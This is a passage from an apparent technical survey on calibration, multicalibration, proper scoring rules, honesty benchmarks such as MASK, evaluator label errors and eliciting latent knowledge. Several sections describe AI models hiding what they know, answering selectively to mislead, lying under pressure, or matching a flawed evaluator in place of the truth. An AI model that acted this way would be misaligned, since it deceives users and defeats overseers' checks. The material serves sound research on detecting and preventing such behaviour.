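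| Language | Expected calibration error | Chance of ranking a true statement above a false one |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.158 | 78% |
| Thai | 0.064 | 60% |
| Hindi | 0.060 | 58% |

The scores have their lowest calibration error in Hindi, where they are only slightly better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Their Brier score there is 0.248, and a constant score of 0.5 would give 0.250. A report on calibration in different groups therefore needs to include a measure like the one in the last column, or readers may trust the scores most where they are least useful.

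Recalibration without groups can't fix this if it only stretches or compresses the scores, because the answers stay in the same order. Corrections by group can change the order. If two answers both score 0.8 and one belongs to a group where only half the answers are right, a patch can lower that answer's score below the other's.

### Claims inside a longer answer

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, and a single score doesn't tell the reader which ones to check. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split each answer into short claims and score them separately. The score for a claim $c$ is

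$$w\cdot\text{frequency}(c)+(1-w)\cdot\text{verification}(c).$$

The frequency is the share of repeated answers to the same question that contain the claim. The verification score comes either from the probability the model gives to the claim's words or from a model's stated confidence in it. If a claim appears in six of ten answers and has a verification score of 0.9, $w=0.5$ gives it a combined score of 0.75. A further step recalibrates the claim scores without using groups.

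On TriviaQA, the claim method gave GPT-4o a calibration error of 0.006, compared with 0.096 for temperature scaling, a standard way to recalibrate the whole answer's score. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.208 against 0.165, because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. For the three smaller models, temperature scaling had the lower calibration error as well.

TruthfulQA contains questions built around misconceptions, and the claim method did worse on it for all four models that could be compared. For GPT-4o, its calibration error was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. Abbasli and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can repeat the same false claim confidently in every answer, so agreement between answers doesn't reveal the error. A method in which one model cross-examines another had a calibration error of 0.112, and they recommend adding that kind of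 check or a search for outside evidence.

The claim method also needs about six model calls per question. In a check of 50 examples, it split roughly one claim in ten incorrectly. The answers contained only about three to six claims on average, so these tests are weak evidence about reports several pages long.

A developer could use multicalibration by treating each claim as a case, with groups such as dates, quotations and drug doses. But claims from the same answer are often right or wrong together. If 250 answers contain four claims each, and the four are always all right or all wrong, the 1,000 labels are no more informative than 250 independent ones. Even perfectly calibrated claim scores wouldn't determine the chance that the whole answer is right, for the same reason that the ratings of two claims from one document didn't determine the chance that both were right.

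### Putting a score into words

Many people find "probably" easier to read than "0.7", but they disagree about what it means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a phrase by the spread of probabilities that readers take from it. The paper represents this spread with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and a larger $a+b$ means readers agree more closely.

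Their system first estimates a distribution for how confident an answer is and corrects its mean using labelled answers. It then searches a prepared list of phrases for those whose distributions are closest to the corrected one, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. On three benchmarks with five open models, the calibration error of the wording fell by 38% to 59% on average, depending on the benchmark and the initial confidence measure. When the correction came from a different benchmark, the error fell by 12% to 62%. The rewritten answers were also better calibrated than answers from a model simply told to hedge.

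Yeh and colleagues also measure how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right:

$$(a+b)\cdot\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\text{Beta after the outcome}\,\|\,\text{Beta before}\bigr).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much one distribution differs from another. A right answer adds 1 to $a$ and a wrong one adds 1 to $b$. If readers take an average probability of 0.8 from the wording, with $a=8$ and $b=2$, the measure is 0.12 when the answer is right and 1.80 when it is wrong. The paper calls this quality "faithfulness", but the measure compares the wording with the outcome, not with what the model believes.

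Three small language models served as the readers in these experiments. They both rated the phrases in the list and judged the rewritten answers, so the improvement may partly reflect the models' consistency with their own ratings. Yeh and colleagues did compare the models' ratings with human ones on a separate benchmark. Their correction also makes no separate adjustment for different groups of questions, so "probably" could match the answering model's accuracy on average and still be too strong for its medical answers.

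## Truthfulness and honesty compared with passing tests

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines an honest system as one that makes only statements it believes, and a truthful system as one that makes only true statements, whatever it believes. Suppose the highest safe dose of a drug is 20 mg, but every document a language model trained on gives it as 40 mg, so the model believes it is 40 mg. If the model answers "40 mg", its answer is honest but not truthful. If it answers "20 mg" because the user seems to want a low number, its answer is truthful but not honest.

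Evans and colleagues propose holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because this avoids having to settle what it means for an AI system to believe something. Under a standard of honesty, strong incentives to say false things could also produce a system that really believes them and so passes every check of its honesty. Since no system can be perfectly truthful, they would forbid only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Outcome indistinguishability (OI) is similar in that a predictor fails it only if some available test can detect its errors.

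These definitions need adapting when a system reports probabilities. A report of 0.7 is honest if 0.7 is the system's own probability. It is harder to say when the report is truthful, since no single outcome makes 0.7 correct. The obvious substitute for judging each report separately is a guarantee about many reports together.

### From passing tests to truthful reports

The best case for treating OI as a standard of truthfulness goes like this:

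1. The system's reports are probabilities of claims whose outcomes people can observe.
2. The reports pass every test in a stated class, up to an advantage of $\varepsilon$.
3. The class contains every test that matters to users.
4. So the reports are truthful enough to rely on.

The first premise leaves out a lot of what a report communicates. A summary that lists nine real benefits of a drug and omits its one serious risk contains no false claim. The developer could add a claim such as "this summary mentions every serious risk" and have experts check it, but this works only for omissions someone has thought of.

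Observed outcomes can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) used a language model to check WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The model flagged 20% of the questions as having the wrong answer in the key, and another 10% as having several correct answers, an ambiguous answer or none. Manual spot checks suggested a similar error rate. If a fifth of a key is wrong, a system that always answers correctly will be marked wrong a fifth of the time, and its confidence scores will have to average 0.8 to pass. Better labels would fix this, but until then the guarantee covers only agreement with the key.

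To establish the second premise, someone has to check that the system passes. Okoroafor's hardness result, described earlier, means that a precise check can be infeasible, but rough estimates are easier. For a predictor with 20 different scores, his method estimates the error to within a factor of about 4.5, plus a small additive error, using fewer than 80 calls to an error-minimisation oracle.

The third premise is about users, so data on outcomes can't confirm it. Omniprediction helps, because one predictor can serve everyone whose losses belong to a stated family. But a doctor may know something about a patient that isn't in the file, and an engineer may need ten answers to be right at once. Users may also care whether the system is holding something back, which a test that compares reports with outcomes doesn't measure.

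If all three premises hold, people can reasonably rely on the reports for the decisions the tests cover. But reports can be reliable in this sense without being truthful, as three examples show.

### Three systems that pass

**Concealing the answer.** Suppose a model reviews 1,000 computer programs that it wrote, and it knows which half contain a hidden flaw. No test in the class can identify the flawed programs better than chance. If the model gives every program a 0.5 chance of being flawed, it passes every test, just as a prediction of 0.5 did in the population with hidden halves. A model that could not tell which programs were flawed would give the same reports, so comparing reports with outcomes cannot distinguish the two models.

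Users are no worse off than they would be with the ignorant model, which they would have been right to rely on. This supports the conclusion about reliance. But the reports are not honest, because the model's own probabilities are 0 and 1. Someone who installs one of the programs also takes a 50% risk that an honest report would have removed.

**Being completely wrong about a few cases.** Suppose a system makes a million claims. Its probabilities are exactly right for 990,000 of them, but it gives probability 1 to the other 10,000, all of which are false. A test's advantage can't exceed the average distance between $p$ and $p^*$, which is 0.01 here. So at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the system passes every test, including those with unlimited computing power, even if all 10,000 false claims are about the same drug.

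Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 would reduce the limit to 100 such claims in a million, but achieving multicalibration at that level takes about a trillion outcomes, even at the best possible rate. Auditing the drug separately takes far less data, since a few labelled answers would expose the problem, but the auditor has to think of checking that drug.

An auditor can also find these errors by random sampling. A sample of 500 claims has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a single false claim refutes a probability of 1. The auditor can therefore add a separate limit on how often claims with very high scores may be false.

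**Choosing which questions to answer.** Suppose a manufacturer's model answers questions about the safety of 1,000 products, 900 of which are safe. It assigns probability 1 to each of the 900 being safe and declines to answer about the rest. All its answers are true, so no test of the answered questions has any advantage in distinguishing them from the real outcomes. But a customer who looks only at the answers may conclude that every product is safe. A system that never answers also makes no false or dishonest statements.

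The auditor can test the model on every question by requiring a probability for each one, even if users don't see that probability. This doesn't settle which questions the model should decline, and declining is often right. Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right. If it declines 400 at random, about 60% of its answers will be right, but if it declines exactly the 400 it would get wrong, all of its answers will be right. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that how close a model gets to this ideal depends on how well it can forecast its own mistakes. An auditor who knows the outcomes of the declined questions can therefore check whether the model declined the ones it was likely to get wrong or the ones with unwelcome answers.

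### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The model that wrote the programs could pass the tests without revealing the information it had. A proper scoring rule gives it an incentive to reveal that information. Under such a rule, forecasters minimize the loss they expect by reporting the probability they believe.

Squared error is proper. If a forecaster believes that a claim has probability $q$ of being true and reports $r$, the algebra that split the Brier score earlier gives an expected loss of

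$$(r-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $r=q$. When $q=0.7$, the expected loss is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is $q(1-r)+(1-q)r$, which is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1. A forecaster scored this way minimizes expected error by rounding every probability to 0 or 1.

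Under squared error, the model that knows which programs are flawed loses 0.25 per program if it reports 0.5 and nothing if it tells the truth. If it optimizes only the score, it will tell the truth. But any other reward for concealment worth more than 0.25 per program would outweigh this loss, and a much smaller reward would be enough for a small lie, since shifting a probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss.

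### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Many common measures of calibration error are not proper. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which outcomes come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second is always no, and the third is always yes. A forecaster who knows this should announce 0.5, 0 and 1. But over 100 blocks, the number of yeses among the coin tosses will typically differ from 50 by about four, so these forecasts will have an expected calibration error of about 0.013.

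A strategic forecaster can reduce its calibration error to zero. If the toss comes up yes, it announces 0.5 again for the second outcome, which is certain to be no. If the toss comes up no, it instead announces 0.5 for the third outcome, which is certain to be yes. Each block then contains two forecasts of 0.5, one followed by a yes and one by a no, so the calibration is perfect. But the average squared error doubles from 0.083 to 0.167, because the forecaster pretends to be unsure of an outcome it knows.

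Misreporting can also lower a forecaster's measured error when it makes all its predictions before seeing any outcomes. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If the forecaster reports them truthfully, almost every forecast is different, so nearly every group of cases with the same forecast contains a single outcome. The measured frequency in such a group is 0 or 1, and the expected calibration error is about 0.48. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time gets about 0.013 with 1,000 cases. Grouping the forecasts into wider ranges reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For the standard measures examined in the paper, replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

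Squared error doesn't have this problem, but it isn't a measure of calibration. A calibration measure should shrink towards zero as the sample grows if the forecaster is calibrated, and stay above zero if not. If a forecaster correctly gives fair coins a 0.5 chance of heads, the squared error stays at 0.25 however many coins there are.

Hartline and colleagues built a measure that has all these properties for predictions made in advance. It splits the $T$ forecasts at a random threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two totals, and averages over all thresholds:

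$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t<\theta}(r_t-o_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge\theta}(r_t-o_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

The proof that it rewards honesty is like the one for squared error. For independent outcomes with true probabilities $p_t$, the expected squared total on one side of the threshold is

$$\Bigl(\sum(r_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum p_t(1-p_t).$$

Every case falls on one side or the other, so the second terms add up to the same amount whatever the forecaster reports. The first terms are zero when every $r_t$ equals $p_t$, so no other report has a lower expected error. Ordinary measures lack this property because they divide by the size of each group or take absolute values, so the amount of random error depends on how the forecasts are grouped.

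In the example with 1,000 cases, honest forecasts have an expected error of about 0.00024 on the new measure, and always forecasting 0.5 gives about 0.00025. The measure no longer rewards hiding information, but it penalizes it only very slightly. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to questions with more than two possible answers.

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can use later forecasts to cancel earlier errors. Haghtalab and colleagues make this harder by scoring a random subset of the rounds. The forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count, so it can't cancel them precisely, and honest forecasting is optimal up to a constant factor. But *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that scoring a random subset doesn't make U-calibration, a measure based on how well forecasts serve decision-makers,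 truthful. Forecasters can still improve their U-calibration score by exaggerating their uncertainty.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can entirely remove the incentive to misreport in this setting if it also reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. Suppose ten fair coin tosses come before ten outcomes that are certain to be yes. About once in a thousand times, all ten tosses come up no. An honest forecaster then looks badly miscalibrated, because it forecast 0.5 ten times and none of those outcomes was yes. It would look perfectly calibrated if it also forecast 0.5 for the ten certain outcomes.

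Since such histories are rare, the incentive can be very small. Gokul and colleagues get close to full honesty by subtracting an allowance for random error from an existing measure, counting anything below zero as zero, and adding a small multiple of the squared error. An honest forecaster usually falls within the allowance and so has no excess error to cancel, while the squared error penalizes misreporting.

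These measures are called "truthful" because they reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe, which is honesty in the terms of Evans and colleagues. A forecaster with mistaken beliefs would still expect to score best by reporting them.

### When someone else can predict a predictor's errors

A predicted probability implies an estimate of its own error. For example, a prediction of 0.8 implies an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) study when another program, called a loss predictor, can improve on this estimate.

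The earlier predictor gives 0.8 to every medical answer, although only half are right, and medical questions make up a fifth of the total. Its average squared error on these answers is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, but the implied estimate is 0.16. A loss predictor that outputs 0.34 for medical questions and copies the implied estimate elsewhere is more accurate than the implied estimate alone. Gollakota and colleagues measure its advantage by how much it lowers the squared error of the loss estimates. Here the reduction is 0.2 × (0.34 − 0.16)², or about 0.0065.

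They prove that such an advantage always reveals a failure of multicalibration. For squared error, the difference between the actual and the implied loss is

$$(o-p)^2-p(1-p)=(o-p)(1-2p).$$

Predicting this difference therefore requires information about $o-p$, the error in the probability. If a loss predictor has advantage $a$, some test built from it shows a multicalibration error of at least $a/2$. Conversely, a multicalibration error of size $\beta$, once weighted by $1-2p$, yields a loss predictor with an advantage of at least $\beta^2$. An auditor can thus look for multicalibration failures by training ordinary regression software to predict the losses.

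The experiments used two small tabular datasets from banking, with six kinds of predictor and four kinds of loss predictor. Loss predictors had a larger advantage over models that were worse calibrated on their worst group, and almost none over models that were well calibrated to begin with. The experiments did not test language models.

The result is relevant to concealment because a loss predictor can also use a model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Some systems have a second output that estimates the loss from these numbers. If that estimate is clearly better than the one implied by the reported probability, the system has computed something useful that its report leaves out. The system could be concealing this information, but it might also have been trained badly. If the loss predictor learned from outcomes or extra data that the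 system never had, its better estimate shows only that the report could be improved.

The method also has a blind spot at $p=1/2$, which is what the model that knew about the flawed programs would report to hide its knowledge. The factor $1-2p$ is zero there, because the squared error is 0.25 whether the outcome is yes or no. No loss predictor can do better than the estimate implied by the forecast, even if it can read every answer from the model's internals. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses with different blind spots. For example, adding 0.4 to the squared error whenever the outcome is yes keeps the rule proper, since the forecaster can't affect the extra amount, but moves the blind spot to 0.7. A report of 0.5 then has a loss of 0.65 on yes and 0.25 on no, so a loss predictor that can find the answers inside the model has a large advantage over the implied estimate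 of 0.45.

This approach works only if the auditor has outcomes to learn from and the model stores the relevant information in a form that the loss predictor can use. If the auditor finds no advantage, the information may be absent or stored in a form too complicated to find.

### Measuring honesty separately from accuracy

Another way to look for dishonesty is to ask a model the same question under different conditions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie.

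Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. In other prompts, the model gets three neutral questions about the fact, plus two indirect ones if the answer is yes or no. A second language model works out which answer the first commits to in each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the model gives the same false answer throughout, it counts as inaccurate but not as lying.

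Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). So a model's score on a test of factual accuracy is poor evidence of its honesty.

These figures are affected by the benchmark's treatment of evasion, since a model that evades the question or shows no consistent belief isn't counted as lying. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded or shown no belief in at least 27%. The benchmark also doesn't count misleading omissions. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a training method that roughly halved two models' lie rates under pressure to misstate facts. But one variant's low lie rate on the model QwQ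 isn't evidence of honesty, because the model never finished its reasoning in 32% of cases, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had made up.

Later work shows wide differences between models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model, a programming model, has an honesty score of about 45%, similar to most of the models it was compared with, while gpt-oss-120b has 88.3%. These scores leave out examples where the evaluators couldn't identify a belief. A model can also become more honest without learning anything new. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B as it wrote, which raised its share of honest answers from 54% to 76–81%. A high score doesn't show that a model is bad at deceiving. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored well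 on MASK but still won about as often as the average model when playing the imposter in a game of deception.

Labels for individual lies are less reliable than comparisons between models. Ren and colleagues found that their automatic labels agreed with human ones 86% of the time. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a language model that read whole transcripts often found lies in ones that MASK labels honest. Errors in answer keys can also make honest answers look like lies. *Did you lie?* examined a dataset that puts models under pressure with WMDP questions, and found that a reviewing model rejected the answer marked correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

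Lies are also hard to distinguish from changes of mind. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asks a model a science question without context, then asks again after the user claims expertise and names a preferred answer. It counts a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model might reasonably give some weight to the opinion of someone with a doctorate in mathematics. To avoid counting reasonable changes of mind as lies, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that present new evidence.

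*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a narrower definition of belief. It asks the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, and keeps only questions where the answers agree with the known facts. A statement the model makes while playing another character counts as a lie if it contradicts those answers.

All these methods infer a model's belief from its answers when it has no apparent reason to lie. The model that wrote the flawed programs could answer that it doesn't know, both with and without pressure to lie, and MASK would record no belief and no lie.

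## Claims whose truth nobody can observe

Every guarantee described so far depends on someone obtaining outcomes, as when an engineer who doubts that a program is safe keeps examining it until a hidden flaw turns up. But outcomes can take years to arrive or be expensive to obtain, and some claims never have one.

### How a claim's truth becomes known

| When the truth becomes known | Example | What an auditor can estimate |
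|---|---|---|
| Soon | It will rain tomorrow | Any of the guarantees, given enough data |
| Late | This patient will survive five years | The same guarantees, for patients of five years ago |
| At great cost | This program has no security flaw | Overall calibration, and errors in a few large groups |
| Only through someone's judgement | This summary is fair | How closely the predictor matches the judges |
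| Never | This drug saved Ana's life | At most, some averages that limit the answer |

To avoid waiting five years, a developer can test today's predictor on files from five years ago. But if a new drug has since raised survival from 70% to 80%, a score of 0.7 that passes on the old files is now 0.1 too low. Language models add another difficulty, because a recent model's training data may include the outcomes of the old cases.

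When checks are slow, only rough guarantees are practical. Suppose an expert needs a day to check one program for flaws. A hundred checks are enough for a rough estimate of the overall rate of flaws. But multicalibration at $\varepsilon=0.01$ needs about a million outcomes, which would take the expert about 4,000 working years to check.

Claims about what would have happened otherwise are even harder to check. A drug saved Ana's life if she survived with it and would have died without it. Suppose 70% of patients in a randomised trial survive with the drug and 50% survive without it. The trial can test predictions of either rate, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The share of patients the drug saves could be anything from 20% to 50%, and a larger trial wouldn't narrow that range.

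A system's reports about its own inner states have a similar problem. Suppose a model reports that it was 60% sure of each answer, and 60% of the answers are right. The reports are calibrated as predictions of correctness. But if the model had internally computed a probability of 90% each time, the reports are false as descriptions of its state, and nobody could detect this from a record of which answers were right.

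### Evaluator labels in place of outcomes

When developers lack outcomes, they usually ask a person or another model to judge the answers. Let $e$ be the evaluator's label, 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", and let $e^*(x)$ be the probability that the evaluator accepts answer $x$. With labels in place of outcomes, outcome indistinguishability (OI) requires

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(x,e;p)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde o;p)=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A}.$$

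The true outcome no longer appears, so a predictor that meets this condition is indistinguishable from the evaluator. To see how far it can be from the truth, we can split a test's signed advantage on real outcomes into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p)\,\delta_A]=\mathbb{E}[(p^*-e^*)\,\delta_A]+\mathbb{E}[(e^*-p)\,\delta_A].$$

The last term is at most $\varepsilon$ in size. The term before it measures how well the test distinguishes the evaluator's labels from the truth, and collecting more labels from the same evaluator doesn't reduce it.

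Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to legal questions, of which 7,000 are right. Of the 3,000 wrong answers, 500 rely on court rulings that don't exist. The evaluators don't look up rulings, so they accept all 500. They judge every other answer correctly, so they wrongly accept 5% of the answers, all of which rely on nonexistent rulings.

A predictor that learns these labels perfectly gives 1 to 7,500 answers and 0 to the other 2,500. No test can distinguish the labels from the predictor's simulated outcomes, even with unlimited computing power and access to the predictor's code. But a test run on the true outcomes could output 1 whenever an answer relies on a nonexistent ruling and is marked right. It would output 1 on 5% of simulated outcomes and never on true ones. Of the answers the predictor scores 1, 93% are right, but none of those that rely on nonexistent rulings are.

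A truthful predictor would do worse on these labels. It would give 0 to the 500 answers, and a test could detect the disagreement with an advantage of 0.05. The patching algorithm would find a gap of +1 in that group and change the truthful scores from 0 to 1.

### When label errors can be corrected

Errors that occur equally often everywhere do less harm. Let $q_1$ be the evaluator's sensitivity, the chance of accepting a right answer, and let $q_0$ be its specificity, the chance of rejecting a wrong one. If both are the same for every answer, then

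$$e^*(x)=q_1\,p^*(x)+(1-q_0)(1-p^*(x)),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p^*(x)=\frac{e^*(x)+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct accuracy figures based on a language model's judgments of answers. Developers estimate the rates from a smaller set of answers that people have also labelled. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so it doesn't correct errors in those labels.

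In the legal example, $q_1$ is 1 and $q_0$ is 2,500/3,000, or 0.833. The evaluators accept 75% of answers, and the formula turns this into the correct overall accuracy of 70%. But it fails when we apply it to each kind of answer separately. The answers with invented rulings are all wrong, but the evaluators accept all of them, so the formula estimates their accuracy as 1. The evaluators reject all the other wrong answers, and the formula estimates their accuracy as −0.2, an impossible probability. These errors cancel in the average, so the overall figure can be correct even when the estimates for particular groups are wrong.

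*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates judges whose two rates are the same for every item, with people labelling about 20, 100 or 200 of 2,000 items. For its weakest judge, both rates are 0.6, so the denominator in the formula is 0.2 and any error in the measured acceptance rate is multiplied by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates depend on how representative the human-labelled set is and can become unstable when it is small. In its tests on biology questions, diagnostics could reveal that a comparison between models was unreliable, but they couldn't fully repair it when the judge was poor.

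Some methods need no clean labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimates multicalibration error from weak labels, which give only partial or indirect information about the outcome. In a simulation where the process that produced the labels was known, the estimation error shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. To use this method in the legal example, the developer would have to know that evaluators accept invented rulings, and anyone who knew that could check the rulings directly.

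Similar errors occur outside AI evaluation. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists studies of medical programs that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for health. It also lists work on court programs that used re-arrest as the outcome, although arrest rates differ between Black and white defendants. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows that linear regression estimates stay biased, however much data there is, if label errors are related to the predictors.

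Someone who looked up every ruling in a small random sample would probably expose the invented ones. This works because anyone who makes the effort can find out whether a ruling is real.

### A reporter that says what people would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where people can't find out the truth by looking more closely. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps. A model predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because someone has stolen the diamond and made the camera show a picture of it.

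To predict accurately what the camera will show after this kind of tampering, the prediction model must represent the tampering somehow. In that sense, it contains the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge". They restrict the task to plain questions with clear answers, such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

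The developers add a second output to the model, called a reporter, which reads the model's internal representations and answers questions. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. Training could produce a direct translator, which reads the diamond's location from the model's representations and puts it into words. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude.

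| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a human viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen in plain view | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera showing a picture of it | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only scenes like those in the top two rows, both reporters give the right answer every time. Each label is as likely under one reporter as under the other, so by Bayes' rule no number of labels changes the odds between them. Which reporter training finds therefore depends on something other than the labels.

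If a scene like the one in the bottom row gets into the training data, the human simulator has a lower loss than the translator because it matches the mistaken label. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) makes the same point about a list of answers marked right or wrong, one of them incorrectly. The rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the whole list, including the mistake that "tell the truth" can't fit. Christiano and colleagues think a few errors might be tolerable if training otherwise favoured the translator. For example, if training needed only 10,000 labels, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable.

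People could also stage thefts that fool the viewer and label them by what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would then give wrong answers in training. But training could produce a reporter that simulates an expert who checks for every trick people know. This reporter would match all the labels and still miss any tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues argue that even data produced with help from AI assistants, through debate or similar methods, may not be enough.

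### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. A diagram contains facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and a reward. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent sees the fact before deciding.

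A fact is observable for an agent if it has an arrow into the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. In one example, an AI weather reporter sees measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the reporter can make an informed guess about it. But if the developers have no record of sunshine, their training reward can't depend on it directly. A latent fact can become observable later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

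One diagram describes the real environment, and a second, $\mathcal{M}^A$, describes what the agent believes about it. For a question about $Y$, the answer $y$ is truthful if $Y=y$. It is honest if it is the agent's best guess, meaning that

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid\text{observations})\ \ge\ \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat y\mid\text{observations})\quad\text{for every possible answer }\hat y.$$

This definition covers plain assertions such as "the sun is shining", not stated probabilities, so the honest answer is the same whether the agent is 51% or 99% sure.

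Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution in a stated set. They prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. This suggests that rewarding true answers could produce honesty, but in practice the reward comes from an evaluator.

If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The invented rulings are an example, because an agent that can recognise them gets more reward by calling those answers right. Random mistakes are not learnable in this sense if they are rare. If an evaluator who is otherwise always right reverses one verdict in 20 at random, the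 true answer is still the best guess about the verdict.

The main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. Suppose an engineer labels short pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. After training, the agent meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define two goals. One is to give the answer that is most likely to be true, and the other is to give the answer that matches the engineer's verdict.
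2. The engineer is always right in training, so the same behaviour achieves both goals there.
3. Consider an agent that pursues the engineer's verdict everywhere and is very good at predicting it. In training, it does as well as any agent could. If the training method might produce any agent that performs this well, it might produce this one.
4. On the subtle flaw, this agent predicts that the engineer will approve the code. It therefore calls the code correct, although its own best guess is that the code is flawed.

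So a training method cannot guarantee an honest agent if it relies only on feedback about behaviour and does not favour some equally successful agents over others.

### What the theorem leaves open

The argument depends mostly on its third step, where Friedl and colleagues assume that the training method is "indifferent", meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of the robustly capable agents. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. But two agents with the same training reward may not be equally likely to result from training. The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, without estimating the risk that it won't. It would still hold if training produced an honest agent 99.9% of the time, or 0.1% of the time.

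Other assumptions make the setting simpler than real training. The agent and the developers use the same set of concepts, so nobody has to translate between different ways of describing the world. The result about learnable mistakes assumes that an answer affects the world only through the reward, which wouldn't be true of a public forecast about a bank.

A developer could try to show that training is very likely to produce honest agents. If 300 separately trained systems all answered test questions honestly, the developer could be 95% confident that training produces a dishonest system less than about 1% of the time. But someone would need to know the answers to the test questions, and the developer would have to assume that the result also holds for questions nobody can check.

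Training could also be designed to favour honest reporters. A direct translator only has to look up where the diamond is, while a human simulator has to reproduce human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues point out that the penalty could instead favour the simulator if the model's concepts were so unfamiliar that translating them took more work than simulating a person.

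Friedl and colleagues suggest developers might provide feedback during training using interpretability methods, which try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. Christiano and colleagues also think information beyond behaviour seems necessary. But a method that learns to read these numbers from human labels can face the same ambiguity. A model might represent both where the diamond is and what a viewer would believe, and the two agree on every correctly labelled scene.

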